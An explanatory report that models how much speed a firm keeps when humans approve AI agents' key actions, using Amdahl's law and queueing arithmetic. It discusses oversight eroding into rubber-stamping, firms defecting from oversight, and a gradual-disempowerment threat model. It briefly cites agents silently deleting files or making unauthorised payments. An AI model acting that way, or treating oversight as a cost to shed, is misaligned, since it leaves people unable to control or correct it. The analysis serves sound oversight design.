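# How much of the gain from AI automation survives when humans keep the key decisions

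## The question and the three ways of keeping humans involved

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other systems, such as by opening files, running code, sending messages or spending money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight takes time because people read and decide far more slowly than software runs, and a competitor that does without oversight avoids this delay.

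Suppose two firms run the same agents on the same work, such as paying suppliers and clearing out old customer records. One firm lets the agents act freely, while the other requires an employee to approve each payment or deletion. How far does the second firm fall behind? Payments and deletions are natural actions to restrict. Mitchell and colleagues name silently deleted files and unauthorised financial transactions among the harms that agents may cause. Fintech News Singapore, reporting on the Singapore government's framework for agents, gives payments as its example of an irreversible action that should wait for a person's approval.

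How much human approval slows the work depends largely on how often the agents need it, how long the employee takes to give it, and whether the agents have other work to do in the meantime. In some kinds of work, the agents do in minutes what used to take a clerk all morning, but every job ends with somebody clicking "approve", so the firm moves only as fast as that person. In others, only a handful of steps among thousands need approval, such as payments and deletions. The agents read, match, draft and check without asking anyone, an employee clears the queue twice a day, and hardly anybody notices the delay.

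A *restrained actor* is a firm, laboratory or state that uses AI widely but keeps human decisions at chosen points. The cautious firm above is a restrained actor even if it runs as many agents as its rival on the same tasks. The rival practises *full delegation*, letting AI act with no human review or approval before or after its actions. Full delegation is an extreme case, and at present mostly a point of comparison. The people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is the current default.

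"Human in the loop" is too vague a phrase to use for measurement. A person may set the agent's goal, approve its plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions, step in halfway, inspect the finished product or investigate after an accident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists all of these positions and notes that each comes with different information, a different delay and a different workload. For speed, the important difference is whether the work has to stop. A *sign-off* is a human decision that must come before the work continues. An employee who reads through yesterday's payments is overseeing the agents but not giving a sign-off, so the agents don't have to wait.

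### Three designs

Under *sampled review*, people check a chosen fraction of the AI's work, usually after the AI has done it. The agents send each payment and start the next job without waiting, while an employee reviews perhaps one payment in fifty. The employee can correct the agents' instructions for next time and can sometimes repair the damage from a bad payment, but cannot prevent it.

Under *exception-only escalation*, the AI decides routine cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Each escalated case waits for that person's decision while the agents continue with the others. The escalation rate is the share of cases passed to a person.

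*Approval of irreversible actions* requires a person to approve any action whose effects would be impractical to undo. The agent can do everything before that point on its own, such as filling in every detail of a payment. While it waits for approval, it can do any work that doesn't depend on the decision.

An escalated case and a request to approve an irreversible action can look the same on the employee's screen, but the first is triggered by an exception and the second by an action that can't be undone. A monthly payment to a supplier the firm has used for ten years is routine, but the money may be unrecoverable once the agent has sent it. A garbled invoice is an exception, but if the agent guesses at its meaning and files it in the wrong folder, a person can correct the mistake. The cautious firm in the example separates reversible from irreversible actions rather crudely. If it keeps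 backups, most deletions are reversible, and it could let the agents make them without approval.

Organisations can also combine the designs, as official guidance already does to some extent. The IMDA, the Singapore agency behind the framework, asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions", and for regular audits of the oversight itself. High stakes and irreversibility are different tests. A small payment to a fraudster is low-stakes but irrecoverable, while a firm can withdraw a bad hiring advertisement that thousands have seen, with some embarrassment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends varying the forms of oversight with the stakes, with case-by-case approval only when a decision exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

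How long a sign-off takes depends largely on what the organisation requires of the person giving it. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed a "leash" that would require the AI to get a human's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The human must understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, so the AI might first have to teach them the background and quiz them on it. Such a sign-off could take an afternoon, while clicking "OK" takes two seconds. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to get rid of the leash because it would slow things down, and thought regulators might stretch it to keep AI out of jobs it could do well. A restrained actor that wants its human step to be fast is therefore tempted to ask less of the human.

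### Approving, and watching with a veto

A person may also be present without having to approve anything. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, reproduces a scale of automation levels that includes both arrangements. At level five, the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level six, it carries out the recommendation unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

Approval and veto have different results when the human does nothing. If the employee is at lunch, a payment that needs approval stays unpaid, while a payment that is only open to veto goes out. A veto therefore limits the delay, since the firm can set the window at ten minutes and know that no payment will wait longer, whereas an approval takes as long as the employee takes. But a veto protects the firm only if somebody is paying attention during that window. This report uses "sign-off" to mean only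 approval.

The sources often use a similar set of labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a human *in the loop*, who approves each decision; a human *on the loop*, who monitors and intervenes on exceptions; and a human *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. It rates approval of each decision as the strongest control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring preserves efficiency but relies on vigilance, which decays. Aggregate review works at any volume but catches harm to individuals late. For an agent working through a long task, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls separate approval of every action impossible by construction.

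The labels do not correspond exactly to the three designs. Sampled review is closest to the human over the loop, except that the reviewer looks at individual pieces of work as well as totals. In exception-only escalation, the person is in the loop if the escalated case waits for an answer, and on the loop if it proceeds unless the person objects. The latter is a veto arrangement, regardless of what the firm's policy calls it.

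A veto is also useful only while there is still time to use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, it is notifying the human rather than giving them control. A firm can lose its veto this way without anyone deciding to give it up. If its agents get faster but alerts still take half a minute to reach an employee's phone, payments can eventually go out before the alert arrives.

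Practice seems to be moving from approval towards monitoring. Many of the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected that shift. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start, with their control gradually relaxed as confidence in the system grows. A defence-surveillance case was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write, defend and attack software, is more worried about the shift. It describes a drift from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to receiving a summary afterwards. This happens partly because people stop properly checking a system that is usually right, and partly because human approval is slow. When a system can patch a security flaw in seconds,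 waiting for approval holds up the whole process, and the paper predicts that organisations will remove the approval step for that reason.

### Why the size of the gap matters

The central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in January 2025, is close to that prediction but applies to the whole of society rather than to software security. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, humans lose control suddenly because AI systems seize power or people deliberately misuse them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence without any such event.

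Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The more important reason, in their view, is that these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs workers, which gives ordinary people some leverage even where nobody consults them. They argue that AI offers a more competitive substitute for humans in almost all these roles. Decision-makers come under pressure to use it, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. As the need for people shrinks, so does their leverage, and a loss in one system feeds losses in the others. For instance, companies that profit from automation can use the money to shape the law. Eventually, people might be unable to change course at all.

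Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to face a significant competitive disadvantage against those willing to cede control to AI, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They expect much the same among states. They consider rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because such rules give up some of the value AI could produce, and the more value they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Countries that adopt the rules alone may also fall behind.

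This is a serious argument, and anyone who has worked in a competitive industry will recognise the mechanism. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the size of the disadvantage, which matters a great deal. If the incentive to evade a safeguard grows with the disadvantage it creates, then a safeguard that creates very little should give people little reason to evade it. The opposing hope is that a restrained actor can keep its human step and stay competitive if the disadvantage is small enough.

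David Duvenaud, a co-author of the thesis, conceded something close to this in an online discussion. He sees the main question as the size of the "tax" for coordinating to avoid a trap in which competition drives everyone to an outcome nobody wanted. He says "we might be fine" if the tax is small, but people may knowingly walk into the trap if it is large. The time a restrained actor loses to sign-offs can be measured, but it is only one part of that tax, which also includes the difficulty of reaching an agreement and holding others to it.

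In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson also raises the question of magnitude. He asks how strong the pressure to compete is compared with the interest that the fairly small number of people running the leading AI companies and their host states have in not losing control, and finds the thesis too abstract to tell. His objection doesn't depend on human oversight preserving most of the gain from automation. Davidson thinks an owner could compete by letting AI make money with no check-ins and still own the proceeds, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what its principals want) could be a good outcome. A reader who accepts that has less reason to care about human sign-offs. The hope of keeping a human step without losing much of the gain matters most to someone who doubts that the AI is so trustworthy, or who wants people to keep deciding certain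 things regardless.

Preserving most of the gain from automation is not enough to make human oversight work. An employee who approves every request within two seconds barely slows the firm down but gives it almost no protection. This is *nominal oversight*, formal human approval that rarely changes an outcome. Some actors may also drop human oversight to gain even a small advantage over those who keep it, which is called *defection*.

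Two measures describe the size of the gap, both relative to the time the work takes without AI. *Retained speed* is the restrained actor's speed-up divided by the full delegator's speed-up. *Retained saving* is the time the restrained actor saves divided by the time the full delegator saves. The two can differ widely. Suppose a set of accounts used to take a clerk a month. The full delegator's agents finish it within an hour. The restrained actor's agents are just as quick, but the result then waits until the next morning for somebody to sign it off. Both firms have saved nearly the whole month, so retained saving is almost complete, but retained speed is very low because the full delegator finished many times sooner. The overnight delay matters little to a firm that only wants its accounts done cheaply. For an actor that has to move before its rival does, retained speed is the more important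 measure. Its low value can be explained by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

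## The arithmetic of a human step in a fast process

Suppose a job takes one unit of time when people do all of it. AI then takes over part of the job and does that part *s* times faster, while people go on doing a fraction *h* at their old pace. The human part still takes *h*. The AI's part, which used to take 1 − *h*, now takes (1 − *h*)/*s*. Adding the two gives the new time, and dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

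total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the new time can't fall below *h*, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. If people keep a tenth of the work, a firm can't finish the whole job more than ten times faster, even with infinitely fast agents.

The law goes back to a short conference paper, without equations, in which Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against building machines from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for what he called data management housekeeping. That share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work seemed to run only in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He put the resulting limit at five to seven times the old rate, which fits the formula, since halving the share to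 20% gives 1/0.2, or five. He concluded that parallel processing was a waste of effort unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. Similarly, faster agents do little for a firm if the employee who approves their payments is already the slowest part of the process.

Most jobs have more than two speeds. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to any number of steps. Each step's share of the original time is divided by that step's speed-up, and the overall speed-up is one over the sum of the results. Suppose paying a firm's suppliers used to take 100 hours. Agents now match the invoices, once 90 hours of work, a hundred times faster. Exchanging files with the bank took nine hours and is only ten times faster, because the bank's system is old. Approval still takes an employee one hour. The new total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 1, or 2.8 hours. A rival that skips the approval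 needs 1.8 hours, so the firm that keeps it has 64% of its rival's speed. The slow bank step narrows the gap in speed because it delays both firms. If the bank were as quick as the agents, the firm that keeps the approval would have only about half its rival's speed.

### One hour of sign-off on a 100-hour job

The arithmetic is simplest with a single sign-off. A job takes 100 hours unaided, AI divides that time by *s*, and the restrained actor then spends one hour on a sign-off that the full delegator skips. (The hour is new work here, not one of the original 100, but this makes almost no difference to the numbers.)

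| AI speed-up (*s*) | Full delegator's time | Restrained actor's time | Retained speed | Retained saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 11 hours | 91% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes | 9% | 99.0% |

The sign-off gives up almost none of the time saved (last column) but almost all of the speed-up (the column beside it), so people can cite these figures both for keeping it and for abolishing it. Retained saving compares the hour of sign-off with the fixed 100 hours that the job used to take, while retained speed compares it with the time the agents take now, which keeps shrinking. At a speed-up of 10, the sign-off takes a tenth as long as the agents' work. At 1,000 it takes ten times as long, although the reviewer hasn't become any slower.

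More generally, if the job took *T* hours unaided and the sign-off takes *c* hours, retained speed is 1/(1 + *sc*/*T*). The restrained actor falls to half its rival's speed when the speedup *s* reaches *T*/*c*, which is 100 in the example. That threshold would drop to 25 if Schulman's "leash" made the sign-off last four hours, and rise to 180,000 if the sign-off were a two-second click. These figures assume that the reviewer is free the moment the agents finish and that the agents have nothing else to do during the review. Queues for review would lower retained speed, but agents could recover some of it by working on other tasks while they wait.

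As with the accounts that waited overnight, retained saving is the right measure for an actor that only wants its work done cheaply. Keeping a reviewer can be a bigger disadvantage for a firm that competes on price. If the agents cost almost nothing to run, the reviewer's hour may be most of the remaining cost, and a rival without a reviewer can charge far less, even though both prices are far below the old one.

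Retained speed matters in a race, and also when each job must wait for the previous job's result. With *s* at 1,000, a full delegator could complete 7,200 such jobs in a row in a 720-hour month, and the restrained actor about 650. With *s* at 10, the counts are 72 and 65. An actor that needs only one result a month loses an hour at either value of *s*.

The table assumes that the full delegator's people do nothing, which overstates its speed. Somebody still has to tell the agents what the job is. If that takes an hour in both firms, then at a speed-up of 1,000 the full delegator needs 1.1 hours and the restrained actor 2.1, and retained speed is 52% instead of 9%. It never drops below half, however fast the agents become. Any human work that the full delegator can't eliminate either sets a minimum for retained speed.

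### Why the last human steps matter most

If people keep 10% of a job, the most it can speed up is 10x. Cutting their share to 5% raises that ceiling to 20x, and cutting it to 1% raises it to 100x. In *The 20x Ceiling*, the anonymous blogger "just a tourist" describes the step from 90% to 95% automation as brutally diminishing returns, because it only doubles the ceiling. That seems backwards to me, at least for speed-up, since the first five percentage points of automation raise the ceiling only from 1x to about 1.05x.

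 In hours saved, the last steps are nothing special, since an hour is an hour wherever it falls.

The ceiling also matters only once the AI is fast enough to approach it. With *s* at 10, cutting the human share from 10% to 5% and then to 1% raises the actual speed-up from 5.3 to 6.9 and then to 9.2. With *s* at 1,000, the same cuts raise it from 9.9 to 19.6 and then to 91. As the AI gets faster, a sign-off that hardly anybody minded before becomes the obvious step to remove.

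In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links and expects growth to accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of them.

Removing the last human steps can also be the most expensive part of automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The paper applies the model to 420 tasks that involve interpreting images. For a single firm, only about 11% of the pay for this work was worth automating, and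 most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rises sharply when many firms split the cost of one AI service.

This gives some firms a reason unrelated to safety to keep people. But the people in the model handle work that the AI does badly, rather than approving work that it does well. The firms in the model also minimise cost, whereas a firm in a race might pay for the extra accuracy anyway.

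Amdahl's law also leaves out how well people do the part they keep. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so has more attention for a difficult negotiation. An employee who no longer matches invoices could likewise read the payment requests properly. The sign-off might then take longer but be worth more.

### Work that people have to redo

Some of the AI's work will be wrong. If people have to redo a fraction *r* of it at their old speed, the formula gains another term:

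total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* + *r*(1 − *h*))

With this correction, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*, even if humans do no other work. Just a tourist proposes the correction and sets *r* at 37%. This limits a fully automated job to a speed-up of 2.7 and lowers the ceiling for a 95% automated job from 20 to 2.5.

The 37% deserves some suspicion. It comes from a survey of 3,200 employees by Workday, a software vendor, and AlixPartners, a consultancy, and measures the share of time saved by AI that people then lost to correcting, rewriting and checking. Most respondents had saved between one and seven hours a week, so applying the figure to a job that AI does almost entirely is a stretch. The figure also includes checking already, so adding a separate sign-off counts some of that time twice.

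Much smaller values of *r* still matter. In the 100-hour job, an *r* of 5% means five hours of redoing. A wrong payment may well come back as a complaint whether or not anyone reviewed it, and then both firms spend the five hours. With *s* at 1,000, the full delegator needs 5.1 hours and the reviewing firm 6.1, so retained speed rises from 9% to 84%. If fixing a mistake after it has gone out takes one and a half times as long as fixing it before, the full delegator needs 7.6 hours and finishes later than the reviewing firm, provided that the reviewer finds every mistake.

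Conversely, if only the restrained firm looks for mistakes, only it spends time on them, and its retained speed falls below 2%. Its rival then delivers work that is 5% wrong, but measures of speed don't reflect that.

### Whether the human part grows with the job

The calculations so far assume that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a faster machine that way. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on 1,024 processors, with between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work done sequentially. For fractions like these, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021 because the group had made the problems bigger. People with a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, while sequential tasks such as loading the program take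 about as long as before.

A restrained actor could hope for the same. With agents 1,000 times faster than people, it could switch from jobs that take a person 100 hours to jobs that take 10,000. The agents then need ten hours per job, and if the sign-off still takes one hour, retained speed is back at 91%. But if the reviewer needs an hour for every 100 human hours' worth of work, the sign-off takes 100 hours and retained speed stays at 9%.

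Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, expects the second outcome. The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. A fraction *ν* of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the human wants, so the human has to specify them. The human also checks the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces that the agent can handle. Each activity takes a constant amount of effort per decision, so total human effort is proportional to *E*. Liang admits that this is essentially bookkeeping, because the assumptions already contain the proportionality. The bolder claim is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or doesn't grow at all. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the growth stops only if all four activities disappear.

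That claim depends on several assumptions, and Liang discusses how each could fail. One is that decisions are independent, but a single instruction from the top can settle hundreds of them. Another is that each decision is either novel or routine. Liang thinks a sliding scale would change little, because any fixed chance of needing a human still adds up over a long task. A third is that checking means inspecting the output, which is false where automated tests or formal proofs verify the work.

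The model also assumes that people know what they want before the work starts. Liang's example is an instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. This takes one sentence to specify and a glance at the accounts to verify. But the owner might not accept an app that is legally dubious or that collapses after six months. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal, and a larger project produces more proposals to react to. Finally, the model assumes that agents don't learn during a task, which Liang considers the assumption most likely to fail. If an agent learned enough from each answer, the human input it needed might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

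Liang's simulations are more encouraging for the restrained actor than the headline result. When 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A much more capable agent that corrects most of its own errors requires 0.36. Of that, 0.30 is specification, which a full delegator also needs to get the same result, and very little of the remaining 0.06 is oversight.

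The argument also concerns reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep every stretch of work between checks at least 80% reliable, a human has to check in every 22 steps, so a longer task needs proportionally more checks. The paper's formula implies that cutting the error rate to a tenth makes checks about ten times rarer. The interval is 4 steps at 95% reliability, 22 at 99% and 223 at 99.9%. These figures don't fit Liang's claim that checks become rarer only slowly as agents improve.

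Proportional growth does not by itself determine how well the restrained actor can compete. If the human's time and the agents' time both grow in proportion to the task, the size of the task cancels out, and retained speed depends on *s* multiplied by the hours of sign-off per hour of original work. If agents become ten times faster, the restrained actor falls no further behind as long as sign-off time per unit of work also falls to a tenth. Liang concedes that the novel fraction shrinks with experience, and thinks the main thing to find out is how fast it shrinks.

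### Nobody has measured the human minimum

These calculations need a value for *h*, but the available estimates reflect how people work now, which may not be how long the work has to take. They come from lists of existing tasks and from studies of how people spend their working day. If a manager holds an hour-long meeting that needed ten minutes, a researcher records an hour. The true minimum could therefore be well below the recorded time. The gain from AI could also be smaller than the records suggest, if much of the paperwork it takes over was unnecessary and an office could have dropped it without AI.

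Estimates of how much work AI can automate vary widely. *Just a tourist* compares economist Daron Acemoglu's figure, that firms could profitably automate 4.6% of tasks, with the consultancy McKinsey's, that 57% of US working hours are technically automatable. These figures imply maximum overall speedups of 1.05 and 2.3 times. Neither figure shows the minimum human time the work requires.

Amdahl made the same kind of estimate, taking his sequential share from a decade of actual computer use. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) considers that share far too pessimistic, because programmers learned to write highly parallel programs and the parallel share usually grew further as problems got bigger. In AI research, the measuring has barely begun. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of a forecast of very rapid AI progress, says that, as far as its author knew, no one had made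 a serious attempt even to list the activities involved.

Sign-offs should be easier to measure than whole occupations, because the organisation decides how long they take. It could shorten an hour's review to 50 minutes, then to 40, and see when reviewers start to miss things. Until somebody does that for a given process, the hour in the 100-hour example is only an assumption.

### Moving to work that needs fewer sign-offs

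An actor slowed by sign-offs can shift effort to work that needs few of them, and so lose less than Amdahl's law implies. How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. As Cunningham (2026) explains in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Amdahl's law describes the extreme case in which it can't, because all the tasks are necessary in fixed proportions. Suppose AI makes 10% of someone's work five times faster. Total output rises by 8.7% in that extreme case, by 40% if the tasks are fairly good substitutes, and by 400% if they are perfect substitutes, because the person then drops everything else.

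METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, works through an example of an engineer who writes documents and code. The value of the engineer's output is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pieces of code, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.

The same formula applies to sign-offs. Suppose a firm produces reports, which need no approval, and payment runs, which need an hour of it. Each would take 100 hours unaided, and the firm does one job at a time. With *s* at 1,000, a report takes six minutes and a payment run takes 66. If the firm needs equal numbers of both, it produces 17% as much as a firm that delegates everything. If it values them as METR's engineer values documents and code, it does best to write many more reports, and it reaches 30%. If a report were as good as a payment run, the firm would write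 only reports and lose nothing, but in practice it still has to pay its suppliers.

People do change their mix of work in this way. Some developers told METR (2026) that once they had AI agents, they attempted different kinds of tasks that suited the AI's strengths. But the speedup on the new mix overstates the gain in value. When coding becomes five times faster and document-writing doesn't speed up, the engineer in METR's example works 67% faster on the old mix of tasks and 200% faster on the new one, while the value of the output rises by 124%.

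Time saved can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor when people take on tasks only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) discusses these as "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Months of work now took minutes, but he had never bothered to build such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

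Rough measurements from real work fit this pattern. METR (2026) estimated from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster, though the true productivity gain was probably much lower. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) suspects that even the value estimates are too high, partly because people in an earlier study overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. An actor that keeps human approval for key decisions, and looks fast because it has moved to work that doesn't need approval, may therefore have given up more than its speed suggests.

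Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, distinguish the short run, when jobs are fixed, from the long run, when firms can redesign jobs and their use of AI together. Buteau, summarising the paper, notes that the economics can change abruptly once AI takes over several consecutive steps.

Suppose the hour of sign-off in the 100-hour job consists of five 12-minute approvals, and the reviewer spends the first eight minutes of each remembering what the file is about. A single approval at the end would take 28 minutes, eight to remember the file and four for each of the five decisions. With *s* at 1,000, retained speed would rise from 9% to 18%, provided the agents could reach the end without taking any action that needed approval.

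## Waiting times, parallel work and the limits of human attention

A sign-off delays the job that needs it, but an agent that has other jobs can work on them while it waits. The sign-off therefore increases *latency*, the time one job takes from start to finish, without necessarily reducing *throughput*, the number of jobs a firm finishes per hour. In the earlier example of a 100-hour job, with AI ten times faster than people, an agent that sits idle during the one-hour review completes a job every 11 hours. If it starts the next job instead, it completes one every ten hours, the same as a full delegator's agent. Each job still finishes an hour later than it would without the review, but over a year the two firms produce almost the same amount.

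This works because the reviewer is busy only one hour in ten. With AI 1,000 times faster, the agent finishes a job every six minutes, so ten more jobs pile up while the reviewer approves one. Starting the next job early hardly helps any more. The firm completes one job an hour, while its rival completes ten. A firm's throughput is the lower of two rates, the rate at which its agents finish jobs and the rate at which its people approve them.

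Review can delay individual pieces of work even when total throughput holds up. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), a blog post by the chief executive of the software company Tailscale, offers a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, nearly all of it waiting. A bug fix that takes half an hour to write takes five hours if a colleague must review it, and about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design. If an AI model writes the fix in three minutes, the review still takes five hours. Giving the AI a week-long project that it can finish in two hours doesn't help much either, because the reviewer will want it in small pieces, each with its own five-hour wait. The post acknowledges that the rule has no theoretical basis, and its evidence is one manager's experience. But it describes a case that parallel work can't fix, where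 a customer is waiting for one particular feature and building others at the same time doesn't deliver it sooner.

Agents also spend time waiting when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which coding agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, with another AI agent acting as manager and approving the plans. The model was working only 26% of the time, because the agents built one feature at a time and had to wait for tests and builds. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Someone who delegates every decision can therefore still have idle agents, and a human sign-off that happens during a slow test may add no delay.

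### When requests arrive faster than people can decide them

Suppose a reviewer can decide 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes on average. If requests came at exact intervals and every decision took exactly five minutes, no request would have to wait until there were more than 12 an hour. Real requests bunch together, and some take much longer than others. The simplest formula that allows for this is:

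average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both rates per hour, and the time covers the wait and the decision itself.

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour the reviewer is busy | Average time per request | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |
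| 12 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At 11 requests an hour, each request takes an hour on average, with five minutes of review and 55 minutes of waiting. At 12, the queue has no stable length because the reviewer sometimes has no requests for a few minutes and can never make up the lost time. At 13, the backlog grows by about one request every hour.

The formula assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and decision times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewer never slows down or takes a break, and that the process has been running long enough to settle. If every decision took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 11 requests an hour would halve, to about 28 minutes, but the reviewer could still handle at most 12 requests an hour.

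The formula may explain the tenfold rule. A colleague who needs half an hour per review and is busy 90% of the time will return a review after five hours on average, ten times as long as the review takes.

Agents can take up all of a reviewer's time even if each one rarely asks for a decision. Forty agents that each take 30 actions an hour take 1,200 between them. If they pass 1% of these to a reviewer who can make 12 decisions an hour, the reviewer is at the limit. At half that escalation rate, an answer takes ten minutes on average. At the limit, if agents carry on with other jobs while they wait, they generate more requests and the queue keeps growing. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the queue can never exceed 40, but the firm loses output. A firm at the limit that buys another 40 agents without hiring a reviewer gets no extra output unless the escalation rate falls. If the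 agents become ten times faster, the rate has to fall to 0.1% for the same reviewer to keep up.

One per cent is low by recent standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported from 2025 data that its coding agent took about 20 actions between human inputs, up from about ten six months earlier. At that rate, roughly 5%, one reviewer could serve eight of these agents. But many of those inputs were presumably new instructions rather than approvals, and instructions are needed even under full delegation.

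The escalation rate may also change as the work goes on. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team in which unresolved escalations carry over from one work period to the next. In the simulation, agents escalate more often as the code builds up technical debt, which is shortcuts that make later changes harder. A team that saves time by letting agents write untidy code can therefore have a longer queue for its reviewers later.

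According to the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), handing more work to AI relieves an overloaded office only if it reduces the human attention that the average task needs, including the extra work when the AI's output fails. Suppose one employee receives 15 invoices an hour and spends five minutes on each, which makes 75 minutes of work per hour. If an invoice that goes through the AI needs only two minutes of checking, the employee can keep up once more than a third of invoices go that way. But if 30% of the AI's invoices also need 12 minutes of repair, each one takes an average of 5.6 minutes, and sending more invoices to the AI makes the queue grow faster.

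The formula also assumes that the reviewer does nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person overseeing an agent is usually also trying to get their own work done with it. A short queue can be misleading too, because tired reviewers may clear it by approving everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this failure under "oversight saturation".

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

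*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, contains the most detailed measurements of agents waiting for people. The study combines records of AI use with employment data, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

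A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes how Anthropic counted employee and agent hours. It calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by a 40-hour week, which probably understates how long people there work. Agent hours include the time of every sub-agent that a session starts, so an employee who runs ten at once gets ten agent hours per hour. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes and agents that run without anyone directing them.

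Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions went on waiting for human input. At that rate, an employee who wants one agent working at any given moment needs about five sessions open. The 80% includes time spent waiting for a sign-off, but also time when the agent has finished and the employee is in a meeting or hasn't thought of the next thing to ask for. Dropping every approval would remove only the waiting for sign-offs, and the published figures don't show how much of the total that is.

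The time an agent spends waiting for an answer matters if it delays something that somebody needs, or if the firm has valuable work that nobody gets round to starting. The idleness is not a loss in itself, because a waiting agent generates no text and so uses very little computing, whereas an idle employee still draws a salary. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Output per person rose despite the waiting, with engineers submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025.

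The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so the engineers can't be reading most of the output. Much of it may not deserve reading, since an agent's running commentary on its own work is counted the same way as a contract. But the table shows that an engineering department that works like this cannot have a person read every line, so it has to choose what people look at.

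Unread code didn't seem to be worse. The study compared agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how much of each engineers later deleted or reverted. Deletions and reverts are sensible measures of ordinary quality, but they would probably miss the rare, disastrous mistakes that sign-off is mainly meant to prevent.

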